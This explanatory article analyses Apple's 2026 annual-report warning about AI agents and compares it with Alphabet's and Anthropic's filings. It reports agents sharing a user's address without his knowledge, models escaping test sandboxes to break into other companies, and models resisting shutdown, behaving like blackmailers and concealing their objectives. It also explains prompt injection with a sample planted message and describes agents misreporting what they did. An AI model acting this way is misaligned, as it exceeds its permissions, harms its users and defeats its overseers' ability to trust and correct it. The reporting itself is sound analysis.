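# Apple's November 2026 warning to investors about AI agents

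## What Apple filed and what a risk factor is

On November 3, 2026, the day after announcing its fourth-quarter results, Apple filed its annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that oversees the stock market. The report covers the fiscal year that ended on September 26. Apple expanded the discussion of artificial intelligence in the report's list of business risks, and reporters picked out a passage on AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, over several steps with little supervision.

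Apple warned that agents may enter systems without authorization, exceed the permissions people gave them and do things nobody asked for. They may also conceal what they did or manipulate information, according to the text quoted in Herrera's Fortune article, *Apple warns rogue AI agents could ‘conceal’ and ‘manipulate’* (2026). Apple said the possible results include lawsuits, action by regulators and damage to its reputation.

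The warning covers Apple's own agents and other companies', but Apple describes no incident involving an agent of its own, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026). Apple has not yet released an agent that carries out complex tasks by itself, according to *苹果警告：AI智能体行为或难以预测，恐引发诉讼、损害公司声誉* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The passage is therefore mostly about other companies' software and about products that Apple may sell later.

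### The annual report and its risk factors

US companies with listed shares file a Form 10-K once a year. The largest must file within 60 days of the end of their fiscal year, and Apple filed after 38. The form contains the company's accounts, a description of its business, the legal proceedings it faces and, in Item 1A, its risk factors. A risk factor describes something that could make investing in the company risky. Management writes the risk factors, usually with lawyers, and SEC staff may send comments after the filing. An outside auditor examines the accounts and signs an opinion on them, but does not do this for the risk factors.

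Apple filed the previous year's report, *Form 10-K* (2025), on October 31, 2025. Its risk factors start on page 5, and the next item starts on page 17. Companies carry over much of this text from year to year, so investors compare each new report with the previous one to find the changes. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* marks new sentences in green and altered ones in blue.

An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, calls for the risk factors section to discuss the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky. Each risk must have its own subheading and a concise explanation of how it affects the company. The rule does not require Apple or any other company to estimate how likely a risk is or put a dollar figure on it.

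Item 105 also discourages risk factors that would apply to any company, and requires any that are included to go at the end of the section. A warning about agents fits this rule a little awkwardly, since almost any business whose staff use them could publish a similar one. Apple's exposure is more particular because it makes the phones and computers on which other companies' agents run, and sells them partly on privacy. EconoTimes reported that Apple's filing links agents' access to personal information to a possible loss of customers' confidence in the company's protections.

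The legal meaning of "material" comes from the US Supreme Court. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it extended the test to people who buy and sell shares. It added that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if it is big enough. An agent that leaked mail from millions of iPhones might matter to Apple's investors even if such a leak were unlikely, and so might a court ruling that made Apple liable for what other companies' agents do on its devices. One botched sale by an agent on one iPhone would not matter to them, given Apple's size.

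A company files a Form 10-Q, which is shorter than the annual Form 10-K, after each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year. It must report in the 10-Q any material change in its risk factors since the last 10-K. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on June 27 has a risk factors section, Item 1A, on page 21. Apple therefore had earlier opportunities that year to warn about agents, and anyone who compares only the two annual reports could date a change too late.

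### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Suppose someone wants to sell a used bicycle online. The seller describes it to a chatbot, such as the standard version of ChatGPT, and asks for an advertisement. The chatbot only writes the text, so the seller still has to post it, answer the buyers, settle on a price and decide whom to give a home address. The chatbot's mistakes do no harm until the seller acts on them.

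A user can give an agent a whole errand, such as selling a bicycle for at least $150 with pickup on Saturday. The agent uses the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that an agent differs because it runs in a loop and can take further steps while the user isn't watching.

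An ordinary computer program runs the model in a loop. It first sends the model the seller's instruction and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run to search the marketplace, post a listing, read and send messages, or check the calendar. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names one tool and its inputs, such as a search for similar bicycles. Nothing happens outside the model until the program runs that search. The program then adds the result (a dozen bicycles priced between $140 and $220) to the text it has already sent and sends it all to the model again. This time the model outputs a call to post a listing at $190. The program posts it, adds the confirmation, and repeats the loop until the model's output marks the job as finished or the program reaches a limit its developers set.

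Two days later a buyer offers $160 and asks where to come. The message restarts the loop. Over its next few outputs, the agent accepts the price, checks the calendar for Saturday and sends the seller's address. The seller may not see any of this until it is over.

Agents can do this kind of errand well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week marketplace that the AI company ran among employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed people about what they might sell or buy. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend, and the agents wrote the listings and haggled. They closed 186 deals, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard, in person. The setting made this easier, though, because buyers and sellers worked for the same company and nobody had to invite a stranger home.

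In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tested Muse, an agent that Meta had just launched, by letting it sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer was standing outside his house late at night. Sataua reported that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to the sale, given out his address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived.

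### Permissions, sandboxes and planted instructions

Whether Muse broke a rule depends on what Robb had allowed. A permission lets a program use certain data or functions. The bicycle seller grants several when connecting the agent to a marketplace account, and the marketplace or the operating system enforces them by blocking tool calls that lack the required permission. But a permission typically doesn't specify what the program may use the data or functions for. An agent that may read the seller's profile and send messages can send the address in that profile to a stranger and still pass every technical check.

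A few days after the keyboard sale, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used an authorization it already had. Meta later traced the disclosure to permissions that Robb had granted while connecting his Marketplace profile, according to an Associated Press report summarized by EconoTimes. If Meta is right, Muse stayed within its permissions and still did something its user would have refused. Apple's warning covers both kinds of failure. Better enforcement would stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but fixing a permission that is too broad requires narrowing it or having the agent ask for the user's approval before it shares the address, and each request makes the agent less convenient.

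Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Sataua that using an agent is "similar to handing someone your keys and a to-do list." Broad access is also hard to take back. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto pointed out in the same article that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the entire transaction history within a second, and that withdrawing access later does not undo this.

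A second way to limit an agent is to limit where it runs. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. If the bicycle agent writes a small program to crop the photographs and a bug in it deletes files, a sandbox confines the loss to the agent's own workspace and spares the seller's laptop. Muse and OpenAI's competing agents, called dots, run on dedicated cloud computers, which gives some of this protection. A sandbox does not help with the address, because an agent that sells things has to send messages to the outside world. Its developers must let those messages out of the sandbox, and the messages can cause harm.

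The sandboxes developers use for testing are stricter and are meant to have no internet access, but they can fail too. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had got around restrictions on internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were running with reduced safeguards.

The third problem is prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, message or file that an agent reads and then follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a buyer replies to the listing with two ordinary lines, then adds a note telling AI assistants that the seller has approved a pickup tonight and that they should send the address and gate code. This can work because the model receives the seller's instruction and the buyer's message as parts of one long text. Developers label the parts and train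 models to give the labels weight, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, and a cleverly worded message may get past it. The buyer needs no password or access to the seller's account because the agent already has both. Apple's filing warns of this risk, saying that malicious inputs may alter how an agent behaves.

Finally, suppose the seller asks on Saturday evening how it went, and the agent reports that the bicycle sold for $160 but leaves out that it gave the address to three people. This is concealment in the sense relevant to Apple's warning: an agent hiding, withholding or misreporting what it did or knows. The word alone does not imply intent. The model may have produced a short summary because short summaries scored well in its training. The reason makes little practical difference to the seller, who now has two more strangers on the way, but knowing it would help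 someone predict what the agent will do next or whether a better reporting format would fix the problem.

### The news reports and the question they left open

News reports that day agreed on the core of the warning but differed in emphasis. Herrera led with "rogue" agents that conceal and manipulate, although none of the sentences the article quotes from Apple contain the word "rogue". Herrera also placed the filing in the context of AI safety incidents from the preceding months, especially the Hugging Face attack. CNBC put the lawsuits and the damage to Apple's reputation first, judging by *苹果警告AI智能体风险* (2026), a summary of its report on the Chinese portal 凤凰网. Herrera wrote that Apple had expanded its existing warnings about AI, while the summary of CNBC's report describes a new risk factor. Apple's shares fell about 2 percent that day, which Herrera attributed to memory-chip costs and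 slowing growth in services.

None of this coverage could settle how seriously to take the passage, because companies write risk factors in terms of what might happen. Apple's sentences use "may," "can" and "could," so they are true whether or not the events they describe have ever happened. The passage also combines claims that have different amounts of evidence behind them. Robb's own experience shows that an agent can send a message its user did not want. The claims that agents resist instructions or hide what they have done need other evidence, as does the claim that any of this would cost Apple money. Judging the warning means checking whether each part is supported by a recorded event or a result from a controlled test, or is so far only a possibility.

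## What Apple wrote and what was new in it

Apple discussed AI several times in the risk factors of its 2025 annual report and the quarterly updates that followed, but it did not mention AI agents. Those earlier passages were mostly about what an AI system might produce, such as wrong answers or copied material. The new passage is about actions an AI system might take, and it makes about ten separate claims. Some are uncontroversial, while others would take careful evidence to establish.

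News reports quote part of the passage and paraphrase the rest. Herrera's Fortune article quotes Apple's sentences on what agents can do, how they may depart from instructions and how they may conceal things. Only EconoTimes reports several other points, which it paraphrases: agents getting around security measures, malicious inputs, early mistakes that grow, the difficulty of testing and auditing, actions that are hard to undo, and the effect on customers' confidence. Its paraphrase is accurate where it covers sentences that Herrera quotes. That is some reason to trust it on the other points, though Apple's wording there may be narrower or more hedged.

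### What agents can do

Apple wrote that "artificial intelligence agents and other technologies can take actions autonomously." Its examples were interacting with computer systems inside or outside an organization, running or changing code, sending messages and completing transactions. These are ordinary things that people want agents to do. The agents in Anthropic's office marketplace, for example, sent messages and closed deals all week.

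In its first example, Apple warns that agents can interact with systems that "in some cases they may not be authorized to access," as Herrera quotes it. In the English sentence, the phrase about authorization applies only to accessing systems. 凤凰网's Chinese summary of CNBC's report runs the clauses together, so its readers would think Apple had said in the same sentence that agents might lack authorization to change code, send messages or buy things. Apple did write elsewhere in the passage that agents may take unauthorized actions of any kind, but the claim about systems is more specific. Confirming it would require evidence that an agent entered a system without the system owner's permission. An agent that reads too much of its own user's mail would not count, because the user gave it access to the mailbox.

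Apple did not define "internal" systems in the sentences that reporters quote, but the word may well include its own corporate network. Apple told investors in its *Q2 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) that AI was increasingly part of its "business and operations" as well as its products. An agent that an Apple engineer uses to write software could access plans for unreleased devices, which would be a risk to Apple even if it never sold an agent.

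### Acting without instructions or against them

Apple continued that agents "may behave in unintended or unpredictable ways," and gave examples that vary in seriousness. An agent can take an action that nobody directed by filling a gap in its instructions. For example, the bicycle seller might ask for a quick sale, and the agent might also cut the price of a lamp listed a month earlier, which the seller had neither requested nor ruled out. Exceeding permissions is easier to define, since it means using data or functions that no one granted. Someone with a list of the permissions and a log of the agent's actions can check whether it happened.

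Apple also wrote of agents "defying directions or resisting instructions." This is a stronger claim, because it requires that somebody gave an instruction and the agent acted against it. Suppose the seller tells the agent not to give out the address until the seller has approved the buyer, and the agent gives it out anyway. Whether this is defiance depends partly on whether the model still had the instruction. A long exchange can exceed the amount of text a model accepts at once, and the program running the agent may then drop the oldest lines, including the seller's rule. In that case "defying" would be a poor description, even though the outcome for the seller is the same. "Resisting" suggests something like an agent that carries on after an order to stop, or changes a setting so that the order has no effect. Apple did not explain either word or say whether it meant to imply any kind of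 intention.

EconoTimes adds that Apple warned agents could get around security measures. For example, a company might block an agent's internet connection, and the agent might then send its data through another program that is still connected. By Meta's account, the agent in the keyboard sale did not have to get around any security measure, because the user had granted the relevant permissions.

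### Concealment and deceptive output

Apple wrote that agents could "conceal actions, hide, withhold or manipulate information," or generate "inaccurate or deceptive outputs." These quotations come from Herrera. EconoTimes and the Chinese reports focus on unauthorized actions and do not mention concealment.

Apple joined the items with "or," so the sentence is true if an agent could do any one of them. An agent that reports a sale at $150 when the buyer paid $160 has generated an inaccurate output. All AI models make mistakes of this sort, but that doesn't confirm the rest of the sentence. For a report to be deceptive, it must mislead, and there should be some sign that the correct information was available to the model when it wrote the report. If the agent tells the seller that it gave the address to nobody, but the log of its actions includes a message containing the address, the report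 is deceptive in a practical sense.

Apple's phrase "manipulate information" covers two kinds of behavior. An agent might alter a record, for instance by deleting a line from a log. It might also leave the record intact but present selected facts to steer a person toward a decision. Evidence of the first would come from comparing the record before and after, and evidence of the second from comparing what the agent found with what it passed on.

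### Outside interference, growing mistakes and weak oversight

Some of the remaining claims are about failures where the agent does roughly what its developers built it to do. The malicious inputs that EconoTimes reported could include doctored images or data files as well as prompt injection.

Apple also warned that a task with several steps can magnify an early mistake. This is a stronger claim than saying that longer tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. Each step uses the result of the one before, so one error can cause others. For example, an agent arranging a sale might misread the calendar and choose the wrong Saturday. It would then offer buyers that date, turn down those who can only come on the right one, and send someone to the house while the seller is away. Each of these later steps would be reasonable if the date were right. Experiments can test whether mistakes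 really grow like this or whether agents usually notice and correct them.

EconoTimes reported that Apple called agents' behavior hard to anticipate, control, test and audit. An iPhone's calculator gives the same answer to the same sum every time, so Apple's engineers can check it against known answers. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps, and the websites and people it deals with also change, so a test covers only a small sample of what might happen. Auditing happens afterward and depends on records, and an agent's own summary is a weak record if, as Apple warned, agents may withhold information. An auditor therefore needs a log that the agent cannot edit.

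Apple said its ability to supervise and control third-party agents may be limited, according to EconoTimes and IT之家. These are agents that other companies make and that run on Apple's devices or access data stored on them. Apple can review an app before allowing it into the App Store, and its operating systems can block the app from using photos or the microphone. But the model behind the app often runs on another company's servers, where Apple cannot see the instructions it receives or replace it when it causes problems. This claim needs less proof than any other in the passage, and "may" is cautious wording.

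Some actions are hard to undo, such as deleting data or completing a transaction, two examples that EconoTimes took from the filing. This point concerns how bad a mistake can be, not how often mistakes happen. A user can throw away a bad email draft but cannot recover a deleted photograph that has no backup. The risk therefore depends a great deal on whether a person must approve such actions first.

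The last claim is that agents' access to personal data could weaken customers' confidence in Apple's protections. This could happen without a leak from Apple's devices, for example if another company's phone leaked data or if customers disliked the idea of software reading their messages. Evidence for this claim would have to come from customers' opinions or from sales, not from a security test.

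### The harms to Apple

According to the press accounts, Apple named harm to its reputation and competitive position, legal liability and regulatory action as possible consequences. It also listed the cost of complying with new AI rules, especially where countries' laws differ and Apple has to change what it offers in some of them. IT之家 also reported that Apple described ethical disputes over automation, AI and superintelligence as a risk to the company, along with consumers' negative views of these technologies, including the belief that AI is unsafe or could harm society.

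Reporters disagree on whether Apple said that an agent's unauthorized actions could get the company sued. According to the summary of CNBC's report, Apple warned that agents could threaten its business by exposing it to lawsuits. According to EconoTimes' *Apple Lists Legal Liability Among AI Risks* (2026), Apple listed liability among the consequences of AI problems in general and warned about unauthorized actions in a separate passage, without linking the two.

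The second-quarter report suggests how both accounts could be describing the same text. It included a risk factor on AI whose heading lists reputational, competitive and financial harm, regulatory action and legal liability, almost the same list that EconoTimes found in the new filing. If Apple added its sentences on agents under a similar heading, then liability is a possible result of everything under it, including agents, even though Apple does not say that a particular act by an agent would lead to a lawsuit. In that case, the list of harms is mostly old, and the new text adds one more way they might come about.

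### What Apple had written before

Apple mentioned AI in the risk factors of its 2025 annual report only within risks that were mainly about something else. It said AI features could add to the usual problems with defective products by exposing users to "harmful, inaccurate or other negative content and experiences." Companies train AI on copyrighted works, and the AI may reproduce them. Apple also said that AI could bring more patent claims and that AI features could increase the risk of accidentally disclosing personal data, and it listed AI among many subjects on which laws were changing. Its warning on cyberattacks did not mention AI.

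Apple made its largest change before November in its report for the quarter that ended on March 28, 2026, where it gave AI its own risk factor. The risk factor lists ten kinds of problem: competition and strategy, recovering its investment, product liability, intellectual property, privacy, cybersecurity, sanctions and export controls, harmful content, discrimination, and online safety, including the protection of minors. Apple conceded that it might not find or fix every failure before it arose, a precursor to its later claim that agents are hard to test. But the whole list concerns "the Company's artificial intelligence efforts." Other companies' AI appears mainly in a new paragraph on cyberattacks, as a tool that criminals use for targeted phishing, for faking a person's voice or face to get past identity checks, and for finding weaknesses in software. Apple did not yet warn that another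 company's agent could go wrong after a customer chose to install it.

In that paragraph on cyberattacks, Apple also wrote that AI technologies can themselves be vulnerable to security threats, an early, general form of the warning about malicious inputs. Apple added in the same report that its products may be "used in unintended ways." Its concern about misuse later shifted from unexpected behavior by users to unexpected behavior by the software, as described in the November passage.

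Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter that ended on June 27, revised four risk factors, which cover supplies of components and computing power, support from outside app developers, political and regulatory scrutiny, and laws on personal data. None of them mentions agents, but the one on scrutiny covers a related problem. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to make certain features of its devices available to other companies' products free of charge, and Apple told investors that this increases security and privacy risks. It added that such requirements had already led it to hold back products, such as Siri AI, in some places. Apple reported no material changes beyond these four revisions and those carried over from the second quarter.

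| Subject | 2025 annual report | Second- and third-quarter reports, 2026 | 2026 annual report, by press accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | Inside five other risk factors | A risk factor of its own, with ten kinds of problem | Expanded to cover agents |
| Actions by AI | None | None, except as a tool of attackers | Agents may enter systems, change code, send messages and complete transactions, sometimes without authorization |
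| Obedience | None | None | Agents may exceed permissions, defy directions and resist instructions |
| AI output | Harmful or inaccurate content | The same | Inaccurate or deceptive output, and concealed actions |
| Attacks on AI | None | AI may have security weaknesses | Malicious inputs may alter an agent's behavior |
| Personal data | AI features may increase accidental disclosure | The same | Agents' need for access may weaken customers' confidence |
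| Other companies' software | Apps may work badly or disappear | The same, plus risks from opening Apple's features to others in the EU | Apple may have limited oversight of third-party agents |

Herrera called the AI warnings expanded, while the summary of CNBC's report called the risk factor new. Both descriptions can be right because they fit comparisons with different earlier reports. Apple's 2025 annual report had no AI risk factor, so the whole risk factor is new since then. But Apple had already created it in the second-quarter report in the spring, and in the fall it added the material on agents, which was in neither earlier report.

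Herrera also quoted Apple as writing in the new annual report that demand for AI infrastructure had produced "constrained supply, extended lead times, and increasing costs," but those words were already in the third-quarter report.

Apple had to file its third-quarter report within 40 days of June 27, so it published the warning about agents roughly three months after telling investors that nothing else material had changed. The timing is consistent with a link to the AI safety incidents that Herrera pointed to, but does not prove one. Companies usually review their risk factors most thoroughly for the annual report, and Apple may have been working on the subject since the spring.

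### What Apple left out

EconoTimes noted that Apple did not describe any incident involving its own agents. None of the press accounts reports an estimate of how likely any of these events is or how much one might cost Apple, or a ranking of which ones concern Apple most.

This silence doesn't mean that nothing has happened. At the start of the risk factors in its 2025 report, Apple stated that the descriptions that follow are "not representations as to whether such matters have or have not occurred previously." If Apple kept that sentence in 2026, as companies generally do with such text, it has told investors not to treat the section as evidence that such events have or haven't happened.

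Apple does sometimes say plainly that a problem is already happening. In the second-quarter report, it wrote that AI technologies "are being used" for phishing and that unauthorized releases of confidential information "occur." In the third-quarter report, it said it was experiencing supply constraints. The sentences about agents that reporters quote use "can" and "may" throughout. As Herrera noted, Alphabet went further in a recent filing and wrote that it had observed agents acting outside their intended scope during tests. Apple's wording could mean that it had seen nothing comparable, or that its lawyers preferred not to disclose it.

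Reporters added much of the context that surrounds the warning in news reports. The summary of CNBC's report mentions OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse as examples of agents. IT之家 mentions the attack on Hugging Face and contrasts Apple's recent announcement about Mac permissions with the company's admission of limited oversight. EconoTimes adds Muse's disclosure of a home address. None of these accounts attributes the examples to Apple's filing, so the examples don't show which events, if any, Apple had in mind.

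"Rogue" appears to be Herrera's word too. It is absent from the sentences quoted from Apple, and neither EconoTimes nor the Chinese reports attribute any such term to the company. The word changes the meaning by suggesting that an agent hides things because it has turned against its user. The sentences quoted from Apple don't include that condition, so they also apply to an agent that does exactly the job it was given but leaves an embarrassing step out of its summary.

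## What other companies tell investors, and how much such warnings reveal

Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both warned investors about AI agents in the eight days before Apple did, and described some of the same dangers. Unlike Apple, each also reported things that its own systems had already done.

### What Alphabet and Anthropic reported

Alphabet gave its warning in its 10-Q for the quarter that ended on September 30. The filing is dated October 28, the same day as Alphabet's results. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet told investors that agents built by Google had sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked them to do. Herrera quotes Alphabet as adding that such behavior could lead to "severe or catastrophic security and societal incidents, or negatively affect human rights."

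Only the part of Alphabet's statement about testing is an observation; the catastrophe is still a possibility. Neither Rijo nor Herrera reports how often agents acted outside their intended scope in testing or what they did. That description covers both an agent that tidies a folder nobody mentioned and one that breaks into another company's network. Alphabet's statement therefore supports Apple's claim that agents take actions nobody directed, but it doesn't show how serious those actions are.

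Alphabet added this wording recently. Its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the previous quarter, dated July 22, includes no warning about agents among the changed risk factors. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Alphabet may have had those break-ins in mind when it issued the October warning, though the wording also covers much smaller lapses.

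Anthropic's warning is in the prospectus it published on October 26. A company must give investors this document before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 pages for its risk factors.

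Some of Anthropic's warnings described events that had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that AI models, including Anthropic's, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. Anthropic said its ability to measure whether its models are behaving as intended "may decline as a result."

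Anthropic's other warnings describe only what might happen. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could introduce weaknesses into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models. Anthropic also warned that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Like Apple, it worries about products it doesn't control, since a serious incident with any company's advanced model could hurt Anthropic's business.

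| Subject | Apple | Alphabet | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering systems without authorization | Possible | Not mentioned in press accounts | Observed in security tests |
| Acting beyond or against instructions | Possible | Observed in tests | Observed, including attempts to resist shutdown |
| Concealment | Possible | Not mentioned in press accounts | Observed: models have become better at it |
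| Harm to society at large | Raised as a belief consumers may hold | Possible | Possible |

Anthropic is also the only one of the three companies for which Herrera reports a figure on misuse. It estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. The estimate covers customers' conduct, not agents', but it gives investors a number they can use. As far as the press accounts show, neither Apple nor Alphabet gave a figure for agents.

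Apple may simply have less to report, since Alphabet and Anthropic build and test some of the most capable agents. But the companies also differ in what the public already knew and in their legal position. Google had confirmed its break-ins a month before Alphabet filed, so Alphabet revealed little by reporting that it had observed something. Anthropic was selling shares, and under the Securities Act of 1933 investors can recover losses caused by a materially misleading offering document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. That gave Anthropic good reason to disclose more than a company filing a routine annual report would.

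Herrera includes Microsoft in the comparison because of its products. Microsoft recently announced controls that detect agents and can restrict their permissions or stop them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants businesses to guard against agents much as they guard against employees who might abuse their access. These statements are addressed to customers, who may buy the controls, and don't carry the legal weight of a risk factor.

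### How common warnings about AI have become

Most large US companies now give investors general warnings about AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. The most common concern was damage to reputation, which 38 percent mentioned, followed by cybersecurity at 20 percent.

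Smaller companies are also mentioning AI risk more often, though still less often than large ones. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch, Spanakis and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Many passages were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

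These counts give little information about agents in particular, because a company that warns that a chatbot might embarrass it counts the same as one that warns that its agents have entered other people's computers. But the counts are a reason not to read much into the mere fact that Apple warned about AI, since an investor would now have more reason to wonder about a large technology company that gave no such warning.

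### Why lawyers write so many warnings

Alphabet's warning about AI is a good example of a risk factor from which investors learn almost nothing. In the annual report it filed in February 2019, Alphabet warned that products using AI could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges," according to a copy of an article from the technology site The Verge on thevergetoday.pages.dev. That was the first time Alphabet had named AI as a risk. In July 2026, it told investors that products using AI raise "ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges." AI went from sorting photographs to breaking into companies in those seven years, but Alphabet added only "regulatory" to its list of challenges.

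Critics call such text boilerplate, meaning standard wording that a company could reuse anywhere. They have good reason to trace it partly to the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Congress wanted companies to share forecasts without being sued each time one proved wrong, so the act created a safe harbor from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. A company can qualify by labeling a statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ.

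On November 2, Apple said it expected a gross margin of 45 to 46 percent for the December quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. If an agent then leaked customers' mail from iPhones, Apple paid for an emergency fix, and the margin came in at 43 percent, investors who bought shares because of the forecast might sue. Apple's lawyers could answer that the company's risk factors had warned of exactly this kind of event, a warning that took little effort to write and could save it a lot of money.

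Companies also use this defense for spoken statements. At the start of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Jim Friedland, the company's head of investor relations, told listeners that some statements might be forward-looking, that results could differ materially, and that they should refer to the company's 10-K and 10-Q, "including the risk factors." Those three statements match what the act requires of a spoken forecast. The written risk factors then protect what executives say on the call, even though no one reads them aloud.

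Lawyers get blamed for leaving out a warning but seldom for including an unnecessary one, so lists of risk factors grow. The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Facebook, now Meta, went public in 2012, according to the company filings that Mills charted. Anthropic's unusual business explains some of that difference, but not all of it.

Companies also borrow warnings from each other. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, a partly satirical column, names Wilson Sonsini as the law firm working on Anthropic's listing and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI's. A few such firms advise much of the industry, and any lawyer can read a competitor's filing the day it appears. Three companies that warn about agents within nine days may be reacting to the same news or to each other, so their warnings shouldn't count as three independent findings.

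The safe harbor only partly explains why companies write long warnings. Courts have refused to treat vague boilerplate as meaningful, so it also gives companies a reason to be specific. It covers only statements about the future, and it does not apply to IPOs. Anthropic could not rely on this part of the 1995 act for its prospectus, so the act's protection does not explain why it wrote 93 pages.

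### What researchers have found in risk factors

Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014) tested whether risky companies write different risk factors from safe ones, and whether investors respond to them. Neither would be expected if risk factors were only legal padding. Their paper, *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, used reports from the first years after the SEC made the section compulsory in 2005. They counted words associated with different types of risk, such as lawsuits or debt, in each company's section and compared the counts with signs of risk from outside the section, such as how much the company had borrowed.

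Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they gave more space to the types of risk they faced. The disclosures were also related to how much the share price moved afterward and to how investors valued the company. Risk factors therefore contained information on average, but any one passage may not, and a word count would not distinguish Apple's "can" from Anthropic's "gained access".

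Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) came closer to that difference in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*. They used software that finds names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and amounts of money. Their measure of specificity is simple:

specificity = number of such items ÷ number of words in the risk factors

Investors reacted more strongly to annual reports with higher specificity, and financial analysts were better at judging how risky those companies were. The 75 or so words Herrera quotes from Apple on what agents may do contain no name, place, date or number, so their specificity is zero. A sentence saying that four models had entered real systems would score higher.

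Counting names and numbers misses that Apple was fairly exact about kinds of behavior. Altering code, exceeding permissions and withholding information are different things that someone can check for. Still, anyone who had followed the news that summer could have written the list, and nothing in the quoted words depends on what Apple knows from its own operations.

A third approach is to check only whether the text changed, regardless of how specific it is. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, compared nearly all US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier. One of its four similarity measures divides the number of distinct words that appear in both reports by the number that appear in either. If an old section used 2,000 distinct words and the new one keeps them all and adds 100, the similarity is 2,000 ÷ 2,100,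 or about 0.95.

They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most. Changes to the risk factors section predicted returns especially well. A portfolio based on them earned up to 1.88 percent a month, or over 22 percent a year, more than its exposure to known risks would explain. The changes also tended to come before lower profits and, in some cases, bankruptcy. Investors barely reacted when the reports came out, and prices adjusted over the following months, which is why the paper calls prices lazy.

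This is the best reason to pay attention to Apple's new passage, because Apple had not written about agents before. But the result is an average across a large group of companies, many of which changed their text for harmless reasons. Apple's new lines on agents are also a small part of a section that took up about 12 pages the year before, and the software could not distinguish them from new lines on memory chips. Any profit from the strategy has probably shrunk since it became known. McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 such patterns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* and found returns 58 percent lower after publication.

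Other studies support the critics. *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures* (Bao and Datta, 2014) sorted risk factors into 30 types by computer and found that about two-thirds of the types had no measurable effect on how risky investors thought a company was. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that investors reacted less to these disclosures after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang suspect that fear of lawsuits led companies to list a growing number of unlikely risks.

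Fear of lawsuits does not always make the text worse. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that before 2005, when most risk factors were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risks, updated them more and wrote more readably. Even if Apple added its warning because of lawyers, the danger may be real. Overall, this research suggests following up on new, specific wording and ignoring old, general wording. Apple's passage is new but not specific. Alphabet's is new and a little more specific, and Anthropic's is the most informative of the three because it reports events that somebody can investigate.

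### When a possible risk has already happened

A company that warns investors that something could happen may mislead them if it has already happened, even if the warning is true in a narrow sense. Two decisions by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, apply this idea to risk factors.

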